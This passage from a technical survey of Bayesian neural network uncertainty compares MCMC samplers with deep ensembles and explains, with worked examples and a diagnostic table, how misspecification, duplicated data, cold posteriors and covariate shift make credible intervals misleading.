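| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 91.0% | −0.291 | 0.139 | 75.8% | −0.784 | 0.344 |
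| pSMILE | 91.4% | −0.260 | 0.126 | 77.3% | −0.771 | 0.311 |

Every sampler had a better log predictive density than the ensemble. The difference was substantial on the vision transformer, where the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct class was about 37% for the ensemble and 46% for pSMILE. The accuracies hardly differed, and two of the samplers classified fewer images correctly than the ensemble, so the benefit is in the probabilities rather than the choice of class.

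The choice among samplers matters less. On CIFAR-10, pSMILE and cyclical SGLD are nearly tied, but pSMILE needs less tuning. Sommer and colleagues also sampled a small language model with 10.8 million weights, starting from trained networks, and varied the initial step size over four orders of magnitude. pSMILE improved on the ensemble's perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction, at every step size, while stochastic-gradient HMC became far worse when the step size was wrong.

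Some of pSMILE's improvement over the ensemble may come from extra computation. pSMILE starts from trained networks and continues through the data, collecting more networks to average. An ensemble given the same total computation would have more members, and its log predictive density would probably be somewhat better too.

Paulin and colleagues faced the same question of budgets with SMS-UBU, the sampler that goes through the batches forwards and then backwards. They trained convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, portraits sorted by hair colour, and chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Each network had 15 passes of ordinary training and five of weight averaging, followed by 40 of SMS-UBU, the first ten of which were burn-in. They repeated this 64 times and pooled the runs into ensembles of up to 16.

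At equal ensemble size, the sampled networks were slightly more accurate than the trained or averaged ones and clearly better calibrated. They had better log predictive densities and a lower adaptive calibration error, a version of the ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions. But each sampled member took 60 passes, compared with 20 for a weight-averaged network. It would be fairer to compare five sampled members with sixteen averaged networks, which take about the same amount of computation.

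On the clothing images, SMS-UBU also did better than ordinary and cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC with the same number of passes. Those two samplers were meant to sample the whole posterior, while SMS-UBU stays near a trained network. With only 40 passes, staying near a trained network seems to give better predictions, even though it makes the sampled distribution too narrow.

The SMS-UBU networks used batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using the other images in the batch. Izmailov and colleagues avoided it because it makes the training examples depend on each other, so the likelihood is no longer a product of separate terms for each example. Its use is another reason not to treat the samples as draws from an exact posterior, though it doesn't invalidate the calibration results.

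### How strong a baseline is the ensemble?

These results seem to conflict with a common view of deep ensembles. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, start from the observation that ensembles typically outperform Bayesian neural networks, and offer an explanation. Their argument uses the quantity that variational inference maximizes, for an approximate posterior $q$ and a prior $\pi$:

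$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Normally the prior is fixed. If the analyst can also choose any distribution as the prior, the best choice is $\pi = q$, which makes the divergence zero. Only the average fit to the data remains, and $q$ maximizes it by putting all its probability on the best-fitting weight settings. A deep ensemble whose members all fit the data as well as possible is such a distribution, so it is an exact Bayesian average under a prior learned from the data.

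This theorem is a good reason to stop calling ensembles un-Bayesian, but it does not justify the width of their credible intervals. It holds equally well for any distribution over the best-fitting weights, including one that puts all its probability on a single network and so gives intervals of zero width. The theorem therefore does not determine how much the ensemble members should differ. The learned prior also rules out all weight settings that fit slightly less well, which hold most of the probability in an ordinary posterior.

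The claim that ensembles usually win probably reflects which approximations people have compared them with. In the HMC study, the ensemble was clearly better than mean-field variational inference but not better than HMC on accuracy or log predictive density.

### Sampling part of a language model

For very large models, one can sample some of the weights and freeze the others. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues did this with Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024). They ran ten parallel chains of stochastic-gradient HMC on 218 million of the weights while fine-tuning the model. They also tested whether the model's uncertainty could flag unfamiliar text, using text in Samoan.

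They measured epistemic uncertainty with entropy $H$, which is low when a distribution concentrates on one outcome and high when it is spread out. For $S$ sampled networks,

$$\text{epistemic} = \underbrace{H\Big[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s)\Big]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta_s)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The difference is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more. It plays a role similar to the width of a credible interval but is measured on a different scale.

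The sampled model gave an unfamiliar text a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one 95% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. But it fit English text slightly worse, with a loss of 4.40 instead of 4.20. If that loss is the usual average per token, the sampled model gave the correct next token about 18% less probability.

The comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning rather than with an ensemble of fine-tuned models, so some of the improvement may come from having several models that can disagree. Izmailov and colleagues did compare HMC with an ensemble on CIFAR-10, and its advantage was small. HMC's confidence separated familiar images from those of a similar data set 85.7% of the time, and the ensemble's did so 85.3% of the time. The Llama chains also leave out any uncertainty about 97% of the model's weights.

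### Does sampling take as long as training?

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling has caught up with optimization on computing time. They helped to develop pSMILE, so they have an interest in the answer, but the basic point about the time per step is sound. Duffield and colleagues show that ordinary training and stochastic-gradient sampling are the same procedure with different amounts of noise. In its simplest form,

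$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\eta}{n}\,\hat g(\theta) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,z, \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

where $\hat g$ is the batch estimate of the log posterior's gradient, $n$ the number of observations and $\eta$ the learning rate. With $T = 1/n$, this is SGLD. With $T = 0$ the noise disappears, which leaves gradient descent with weight decay. A deep ensemble is thus a set of parallel chains at temperature zero, and adding noise turns it into a sampler that reaches the posterior in the limit of small steps and long runs.

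Since the steps take about the same time, the comparison depends on how many a chain needs. The parity that Sommer and Rügamer describe applies to chains that start from trained networks. In their example, which uses a small network to predict aerofoil noise, one chain of 1,000 samples had about the same log predictive density as an ensemble of 35 networks and finished sooner. SMS-UBU's sampling takes twice as long as the training before it, which is still practical.

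Reaching the full posterior takes much longer. Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, tried to shorten the time by running many chains in parallel. They found that each chain still took more than ten times as long as training a single network, and that adding parallel hardware could not remove this minimum. Accuracy fell sharply when they stopped the chains earlier. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 1,000 training images, ten HMC chains given the computing time of one trained network got 78% of the test images right, while the trained network got 92%.

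The two findings are compatible because they concern different targets. The short runs that take as long as training explore the area around networks that already fit well. Liang and colleagues started their chains from the prior and wanted them to reach the posterior itself. Someone who needs better predictions can use the short runs, but credible intervals that match the exact posterior take longer to compute than training does.

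Making predictions also takes more computation, because every sampled network has to process each new input. Sommer and Rügamer put the computation at up to 1,000 times that of an ordinary network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They regard compressing the samples into a smaller set as the main unsolved practical problem. An analyst who compresses the samples should check that the smaller set still gives the same percentiles, since a few networks can reproduce the average prediction well but the tails of the distribution badly.

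Sommer and Rügamer's table of successes also needs some care, because they chose the examples to illustrate their argument. One row credits SMS-UBU with a CIFAR-10 result for a network with 73 million weights, although Paulin and colleagues used three other data sets in their main experiments. Sommer and Rügamer say the benefit of measuring epistemic uncertainty is still unclear for open-ended text generation.

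### How much the sampled networks disagree

The digit experiment by Liang and colleagues also measures how much the sampled networks disagree, using the epistemic entropy defined above, and compares several methods with a long HMC run. The training images showed the digits 0 to 7, and the unfamiliar images included 8s, 9s and random noise.

| Method | Passes through the data, per chain or network | Accuracy | Disagreement on correct predictions | On wrong predictions | On unfamiliar images |
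|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 10 networks | 176 | 92.4% | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Short HMC | 160 | 78.4% | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.598 |
| Short HMC, anchored | 160 | 93.0% | 0.056 | 0.265 | 0.459 |
| Long HMC | at least 20,000 | 93.6% | 0.097 | 0.410 | 0.713 |

The networks from the long HMC run disagreed six to ten times as much as the ensemble's. Using 80 networks instead of ten barely changed this, so the ensemble's size explains little of the gap. The ensemble was also overconfident in the Sandia simulation, where the true probabilities were known. The digit data provide no direct test of overconfidence, but the ensemble's low disagreement on images from classes absent from its training data is hard to justify.

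Short HMC runs had the opposite problem. Their networks disagreed three times as much as they should have on correctly classified images, and almost as much on those as on misclassified ones. Pooled chains behave this way when they are still spread out because they started in different places.

The anchored version replaces the prior with one centred on an already trained network, with a tenth of the original variance. This restored the accuracy immediately and cut the disagreement to about 60% of the long run's value, or about 73% with eight times as many chains. SMS-UBU's penalty for moving away from the trained network probably reduces disagreement in the same way.

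The digit problem is small, and Liang and colleagues describe their results on film reviews and CIFAR-10 as comparable. Entropy measures something slightly different from an interval's width, but it is better evidence about the spread of the samples than accuracy or calibration error, and the long gradient-based run had the wider spread.

Studies that report interval size directly have used smaller problems. *SCOPE Before You Sample* (2026) introduces a method that uses errors on held-out data to guide posterior sampling, and compares its prediction regions with HMC's. On six simulated and tabular data sets, the regions were between 1% smaller and 18% larger than HMC's, and coverage differed by at most about two percentage points. The largest differences were on the concrete and building energy data, where the new method, which is faster than HMC, gave wider regions. In the curve-fitting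 experiments of *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, HMC understated the uncertainty but still predicted better than variational inference for every activation function and network width. Variational inference with ReLU activations gave a better balance of accuracy, uncertainty and computing time, particularly in wider networks.

None of the studies of networks with millions of weights reports how often credible intervals contain the truth. An analyst could measure this with simulated labels, by training a large classifier, treating its predicted probabilities as the true ones, and drawing new labels for the training images from them. The analyst would then fit each sampler to the new labels and count how often its intervals contain the known probabilities on held-out images. Twenty such data sets would be enough to detect a failure as large as the ensemble's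 48% coverage in the Sandia simulation. For a network with ten million weights, this is computationally feasible with samplers that need 40 to 150 passes per chain, but not with HMC.

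## When a narrower interval misleads

A sampler can pass every convergence check and still give intervals that are too narrow, because those checks compare the samples with the posterior, and the posterior itself may be too narrow. This happens when the model is wrong, when the likelihood counts some data more than once, or when the analyst deliberately sharpens the posterior to get better predictions. Better sampling only reproduces the narrow posterior more exactly.

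### A wrong model

A model is misspecified if none of its settings matches the process that generated the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that the posterior of such a model still concentrates as data accumulate. It gathers around the setting with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In a regression with Gaussian noise of known standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence between the true function $f_0$ and a candidate $f$ is

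$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_0(x)-f(x))^2\big]$$

so the posterior settles on the available function with the smallest average squared error, however large that error is.

Suppose the true curve is $0.3x^2$, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the analyst fits a straight line. The best-fitting line is flat at 0.1, so its output at $x = 0$ is 0.1 too high no matter how much data there is. The table gives the 90% credible interval for the output at $x = 0$, assuming a weak prior and exact sampling.

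| Data points | Interval width | Coverage of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 36% |
| 400 | 0.08 | 1% |
| 1,600 | 0.04 | practically 0% |

Held-out labels would hardly reveal the problem. With plenty of data, the 90% prediction interval at $x = 0$ contains 89.3% of new labels, because the noise is five times as large as the error. Reliably distinguishing that from 90% would take about 16,000 labels at that input.

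A wide neural network can approximate almost any curve, so this kind of bias shrinks as the analyst adds units. The analyst can therefore test for it by fitting a larger network and checking how far the outputs move. In the example, adding a squared term to the line moves the output at $x = 0$ by about 0.1, which is more than the whole width of the original interval with 400 data points.

Some wrong assumptions do no harm to the fitted function. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a model with Gaussian noise can still recover the right regression function when the real noise has another shape. The width of the interval is a separate matter. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), they prove that the posterior of a wrong parametric model is approximately Gaussian but that its credible sets are not valid confidence sets. *Variational bagging* (2025) sets out the reason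 in formulas. With $n$ observations and an estimate $\hat\theta$,

$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{V^{-1}}{n}, \qquad \text{variance of } \hat\theta \text{ over repeated data sets} \approx \frac{V^{-1} D\, V^{-1}}{n}$$

Here $V$ is the average curvature of the log likelihood per observation and $D$ is the variance of its gradient. In a correct model $D = V$, and the two expressions agree. For example, a model might estimate a mean and assume a noise standard deviation of 0.25 when the true value is 0.5. Then $V = 16$ and $D = 64$, so the posterior variance is $0.0625/n$ while the actual variance of the estimate is $0.25/n$. The 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain the true mean 59% of the time.

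Intervals can also be too wide. In the same problem, assuming a noise of 1.0 makes them twice as wide as necessary. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) likewise finds that credible sets for models with several levels can be overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) reports that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the nominal level.

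Average coverage can be correct even when intervals are too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 at half the inputs and 0.64 at the other half, but the model assumes a single value, estimated as 0.5. For a flexible network, whose output at an input depends mostly on nearby data, the 90% intervals would cover about 99% in the low-noise half and 80% in the high-noise half, so average coverage would be almost exactly 90%. Letting the network predict the noise level at each input removes this problem.

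The remedy in *Variational bagging* is bagging, which fits a posterior to each of many bootstrap data sets and pools the results. In the simplest version, the pooled variance is the sum of the two expressions above. With the noise wrongly set to 0.25, the bagged intervals are 12% too wide instead of 50% too narrow. If the model is correct, they are 41% too wide. Bagging does not move the centre of the interval, so it does little to correct the error from fitting the straight line to a curve.

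### Data that count more than once

The likelihood treats the observations as independent of each other given the weights. If a data set contains every record four times, the log likelihood is four times as large. With a weak prior, the posterior variance falls to a quarter and the intervals to half their proper width. A nominal 90% interval then contains the true value about 59% of the time. Coverage is 76% with two copies of each record and 40% with ten.

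Dependent records have the same effect in a weaker form. Suppose a medical data set has ten images per patient, and the errors of two images from the same patient have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of an average over the data is then larger than independence would imply by a factor of

$$1 + (10-1)\times 0.3 = 3.7$$

A model that treats the images as independent gives intervals about half as wide as they should be, so its 90% interval for the average contains the true average about 61% of the time.

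A random split into training and test data tends to hide this error. Images of one patient end up in both sets, so the network has trained on something similar to each test case. The analyst should keep all of a patient's records in the same set, including when holding out examples for a conformal adjustment. Simulation-based calibration doesn't reveal the error either, because it simulates independent records.

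Data augmentation deliberately repeats data by making altered copies of an image that all keep its label. Counting five such copies as five observations multiplies the log likelihood by five and shrinks the intervals to 45% of their original width. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier work that did this with factors of five and ten.

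The altered copies do carry some information, because the analyst knows that a mirrored cat is still a cat. But this is knowledge about the function rather than four more independent labels. The analyst can include it in the model by averaging the network's output over the copies and giving each original image a single likelihood term.

Overcounting can also come from a programming mistake. The factor $n/B$ that scales up a batch gradient is easy to get wrong, and convergence checks will not catch the error because all chains then sample the same wrong distribution. Wenzel and colleagues found that such an implementation error had unintentionally sharpened the posterior in an early paper on stochastic-gradient sampling and in the original code for cyclical SGLD. Both errors in effect raised the posterior to the power $\sqrt{n}$, which makes intervals about 15 times too narrow with 50,000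 training images. Running the same code through simulation-based calibration, or on a linear regression with a known answer, exposes the error.

### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior is the ordinary posterior raised to a power above 1:

$$p_T(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. (In the update rule of Duffield and colleagues, the ordinary posterior has $T = 1/n$.) Wenzel and colleagues point out that cooling is equivalent to replicating the data $1/T$ times and tightening the prior by the same factor. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability concentrates on the best-fitting weights.

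If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the cold posterior has covariance $T\Sigma$, so interval widths scale with $\sqrt{T}$. At $T = 0.1$ the intervals are 32% as wide, and if the original intervals covered 90%, the cold intervals cover 40%. This scaling doesn't hold when the spread comes from separate modes. In the earlier example with two equal modes at −1 and +1, cooling to $T = 0.1$ narrows each mode by two thirds, but the width of the 90% interval for the whole distribution only shrinks from 2.5 to 2.2.

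#### The finding and the search for a cause

Wenzel and colleagues sampled a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB, using stochastic-gradient MCMC with cyclical step sizes. At $T = 1$, both sampled models predicted worse than a single ordinarily trained network. Lowering $T$ improved accuracy and log predictive density, and on CIFAR-10 it also improved the calibration error. The best temperatures for the text classifier were between 0.01 and 0.2. On CIFAR-10 the benefit persisted down to $T = 0.0001$, where the $\sqrt{T}$ rule would make intervals a hundredth as wide as at $T = 1$.

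They then looked for the cause in the sampler, the likelihood and the prior. To test the sampler, they generated data from small networks whose weights were drawn from the prior. $T = 1$ must give the best predictions on such data on average, so a better result at a lower temperature would have pointed to a sampling error. Both HMC and the stochastic-gradient sampler did best at $T = 1$. On the real data, changing the batch size between 32 and 256 did not remove the effect.

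The prior was a more plausible cause. Under a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, a typical randomly drawn network assigns nearly every CIFAR-10 image to the same few classes, which nobody expects before seeing the data. Yet no choice of prior variance removed the effect, and Wenzel and colleagues left its cause open.

#### Augmentation explains much of it

Izmailov and colleagues found almost no cold posterior effect when they used full-batch HMC without data augmentation. On IMDB, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log predictive density of the temperatures they tried, although colder posteriors had a slightly lower calibration error. They also reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation, using two ways of normalizing the layers.

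| Layer normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Log predictive density, $T=1$ | Log predictive density, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | −0.38 | −0.28 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | −0.43 | −0.32 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | −0.40 | −0.48 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | −0.47 | −0.57 |

Cooling helps in both rows with augmentation and hurts in both rows without it. The best result in the table comes from using augmentation and cooling together, which explains why practitioners who care about accuracy keep using cold posteriors. Izmailov and colleagues concede that a lower temperature may be reasonable with augmentation, because the network then sees more data.

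The effect may also have causes other than augmentation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with each of those three factors alone. *Layer wise Scaled Gaussian Priors for Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025), however, found no such effect in small feed-forward networks sampled with NUTS on tabular data.

#### The likelihood explanation

In 2020, Laurence Aitchison proposed curation, the selection of clean examples for a data set, as a cause of the cold posterior effect. Suppose an image is kept only if four people all give it the same label. If each person picks class $k$ with probability $p_k$, all four pick it with probability $p_k^4$. The correct likelihood for a kept image is therefore the fourth power of the usual one, which is a likelihood with temperature 1/4. The sharper posterior does not overcount the data, because each label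 stands for four judgements. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that, by Aitchison's own account, curation explains only part of the effect.

Sanyam Kapoor and co-authors argued in 2022 that the standard classification likelihood implies more label noise than image data sets contain. For example, suppose an analyst puts a uniform prior on the probability $p$ that a certain kind of image is a cat, then sees one such image labeled "cat". The posterior density is proportional to $p$, with a mean of 0.67 and a 90% interval from 0.22 to 0.97. If labels are almost never wrong or ambiguous, this posterior is far too wide. Raising the likelihood to the tenth power gives a mean of 0.92 and an interval from 0.76 to 0.995. The narrower interval is better if the image is unmistakably a cat, but it excludes the correct value if people would call it a cat only 60% of the time.

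Sommer and Rügamer think the question is mostly answered. They attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the classification likelihood, not to a flawed posterior.

#### The inference method matters too

Approximate methods still show the cold posterior effect without data augmentation. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained classifiers on three image data sets with seven approximate methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. Results across temperatures differed a great deal between methods but were nearly the same for all four priors within a method. Mean-field variational inference improved markedly when cooled, and the Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Methods that train a set of networks and push them apart depended less on temperature, especially when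 they push apart the weights rather than the outputs.

Cheng and colleagues tested no MCMC method and tuned each configuration for validation accuracy, so their study does not show how temperature affects a sampler's intervals. Earlier work with stochastic-gradient MCMC found that heavy-tailed priors did reduce the effect, so the prior's influence may be visible only with methods that represent the posterior well.

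Errors in the approximation can produce the effect even when the model is right. Odgers and colleagues show that in linear regression the cold variational posterior has the same mean as the ordinary variational posterior and $T$ times its variance, so cooling can offset variational inference's excess variance where the data lie. In the earlier example with two weights, $T = 0.5$ makes the variational interval at $(1,1)$ match the exact width of 0.46. At $(1,-1)$, where there are no data, the variational interval is also 0.46 wide, but the exact one is 4.65.

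Cooling can offset batch noise in the same way. In the earlier Gaussian example of SGLD, a temperature $T$ changes the settled variance to

$$V = \frac{T + hv/4}{1 - h/4}$$

With $h = 0.004$ and $v = 100$, setting $T = 0.9$ gives a variance of 1.001, close to the correct value of 1. With $h = 0.5$, the variance is 14.3 even at $T = 0$. The temperature of the samples can therefore differ from the one set in the code, and a run labelled "cold" can have intervals that are too wide.

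### When tempering is a legitimate choice

Changing the temperature is a modelling decision, and in Gaussian regression it is equivalent to changing the assumed noise level. Raising a Gaussian likelihood with variance $\sigma^2$ to the power $1/T$ gives, up to a constant, a Gaussian likelihood with variance $T\sigma^2$. Cooling the likelihood to $T = 1/4$ therefore halves the assumed noise standard deviation. This is right if the original standard deviation was twice the true value. Otherwise it causes the undercoverage described above.

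Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that the same holds generally, so that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a slightly different model. Wenzel and colleagues reject the argument. The difficulty arises in classification, where the class probabilities no longer add up to 1 after they are raised to the power $1/T$. With $T = 1/4$, the powers add up to 0.125 for two classes at 0.5 each, and to 0.96 for classes at 0.99 and 0.01. The missing share depends on the weights, so one cannot drop it as a constant. Curation supplies a valid model in one case, where four annotators label each image and the builders discard it if they disagree. The missing share is then the probability that the image is discarded. An analyst who can describe such a process for the data has a sound reason to choose a particular temperature.

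Statisticians who work on misspecified models usually raise the temperature instead, using $T > 1$ to slow the concentration of the posterior. In the example where the analyst assumes a noise of 0.25 instead of 0.5, $T = 4$ restores the correct width, while a cold posterior makes the intervals even narrower. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* compares rules for choosing $1/T$, which is called the learning rate in that field.

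How one chooses the temperature matters more than whether one tempers. A temperature that optimizes held-out accuracy or log predictive density may give credible intervals with very poor coverage. Anyone who reports intervals should choose $T$ by the intervals' coverage on simulated data with a known truth, and also report the widths at $T = 1$.

### Inputs unlike the training data

More exact sampling can also make predictions worse when test inputs differ from training inputs. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images altered in 16 ways, such as blurring and added noise, at five levels of strength.

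| Method | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC was the most accurate method on the original images and the least accurate on the altered ones. Its calibration error relative to the others varied with the type of alteration.

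*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the reversal. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. The weights attached to them therefore never affect the likelihood, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights to zero. This difference doesn't affect predictions on normal digits, but when noise makes the corner pixels non-zero, the sampled networks multiply them by random weights, while the trained network ignores them.

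The damage is larger in a network than in a linear model. In a linear model, the random weights average out to zero, so the interval widens but the mean prediction doesn't change. Suppose a hidden unit in a network passes on positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero. If its normal input is 0, and 100 corner pixels switch on with weights of prior standard deviation 0.1, the unit receives random input with standard deviation 1. Its average output rises from 0 to 0.40, and the later layers were not trained on inputs with this shift.

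Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the same result for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, including combinations of pixels, and extend it to convolutional layers. On a strongly pixelated version of CIFAR-10, HMC reached 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for a single trained network. On foggy images of digits, one version of a convolutional network sampled by HMC did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%.

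The proposed explanation is that the posterior is not concentrated enough. Cooling it to $T = 0.01$ helped with some kinds of noise but hurt with others, and made little difference on average. It worked better to use a prior that gives first-layer weights a small variance along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. With this prior, HMC was competitive with deep ensembles in most tests. The experiments used small networks, with one HMC chain of 100 iterations for each.

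Whether a narrow interval misleads depends on whether the unseen direction matters. Take a linear model with an input that is zero throughout training and a prior standard deviation of 1 on its weight. When that input becomes 1, the exact 90% interval widens to at least 3.3. An ensemble trained with weight decay has a weight of about zero in every member, so its interval does not widen. If the input is only noise, the ensemble's narrow interval is right. If the true weight is 0.5, the ensemble's prediction is off by 0.5 and the user gets no warning. The training data contain no evidence either way, so the narrowness comes entirely from an assumption, which a prior like the one above at least makes explicit.

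Accuracy on altered images therefore tests that assumption, not the quality of the sampling. A wrong model is also much less accurate outside the training range. The straight line fitted to 400 points of the curve $0.3x^2$ is off by 0.1 at $x = 0$ and by 2.6 at $x = 3$, where its 90% interval is only 0.43 wide.

### Systematic error in scientific models

Scientific models often learn from labels with small systematic errors. One example is a neural-network potential, which predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions and lets chemists run long simulations with less computation. In *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials*, Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav (2022) trained such models for liquid water and a small peptide, using simplified descriptions that merge several atoms into one particle. Stochastic-gradient MCMC and deep ensembles gave similar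 results. Both captured aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty reliably, but neither captured systematic error. Thaler and colleagues conclude that modellers have to reduce this error through better modelling before the credible intervals for simulated quantities can be accurate.

No sampler can correct a constant offset in the labels. Suppose every label is 0.1 too high, perhaps because of a badly calibrated instrument or an approximation in the reference calculation. The posterior then converges on a function that is 0.1 too high. Held-out labels contain the same offset, so prediction intervals cover them at the nominal rate and a conformal adjustment changes nothing. Simulation-based calibration also passes, because the simulated data have no offset.

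Only information from outside the data set can reveal the error, such as a second instrument, a more exact calculation on a few cases, or an experimental value for a quantity that the simulation predicts. An analyst who has a rough idea of the offset's size can include it in the model with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $\tau$, which adds $\tau^2$ to the variance of the estimated function at each point. If $\tau = 0.1$ and the standard deviation without the offset term is 0.025, the width of the 90% interval increases from 0.08 to 0.34. More data cannot narrow it below 0.33, which is correct because more labels from the same instrument contain no information about its offset.

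### From symptom to cause

The table starts with computational causes, because a faulty sampler can imitate most of the others.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat for the outputs is well above 1.01, and single chains give narrower intervals than the pooled samples | Chains in different modes, or unfinished burn-in | Run longer, with more chains from scattered starts |
| R-hat is near 1, but the intervals widen as samples accumulate | Correlated draws from a chain that is still exploring | Compute the tail effective sample size and run longer |
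| The intervals narrow when the step size is halved or the batch enlarged, with chains that travel equally far | Discretization error or batch noise | Keep reducing the step until the width settles, and check against a linear regression with an exact answer |
| The width hardly changes with ten times as much data | Batch noise in a stochastic-gradient sampler | Repeat with full-data gradients on a smaller network |
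| Ranks in simulation-based calibration pile up at both ends | The sampler misses part of the posterior, or the code scales the likelihood wrongly | Check the factor $n/B$ and the temperature in the code |
| Variational intervals are wider than HMC's near the data and narrower away from it | Independence assumption in the approximation | Compare widths separately inside and outside the training range |
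| Simulation-based calibration passes, but coverage falls towards zero as data grow and the intervals shrink | Misspecified model | Fit a larger network or a richer noise model and see whether the outputs move by more than the interval width |
| Average coverage is right, but coverage in some groups of inputs is far off | Noise that varies with the input, or bias in one region | Let the network predict the noise, and report coverage by group |
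| Coverage is good on a random split and poor on new patients, sites or dates | Duplicated or dependent records | Split by group and refit with one record per group |
| The best held-out score occurs at $T < 1$ | Augmentation, curated labels, an unsuitable prior, or an approximation that is too wide | Repeat without augmentation, then on data simulated from the prior, where $T = 1$ should win |
| The log predictive density is good, but intervals for the mean output miss the truth in simulations | Noise dominates the score | Apply the interval score to the true function |
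| Accuracy or coverage collapses on shifted inputs | Directions that the training data never varied, or a wrong model outside its range | Compare priors on the first-layer weights, and check whether the intervals widen with distance from the data |
| Held-out labels are covered, but an independent measurement is not | Systematic error in the labels | Add an offset with its own prior, and calibrate against the second source |
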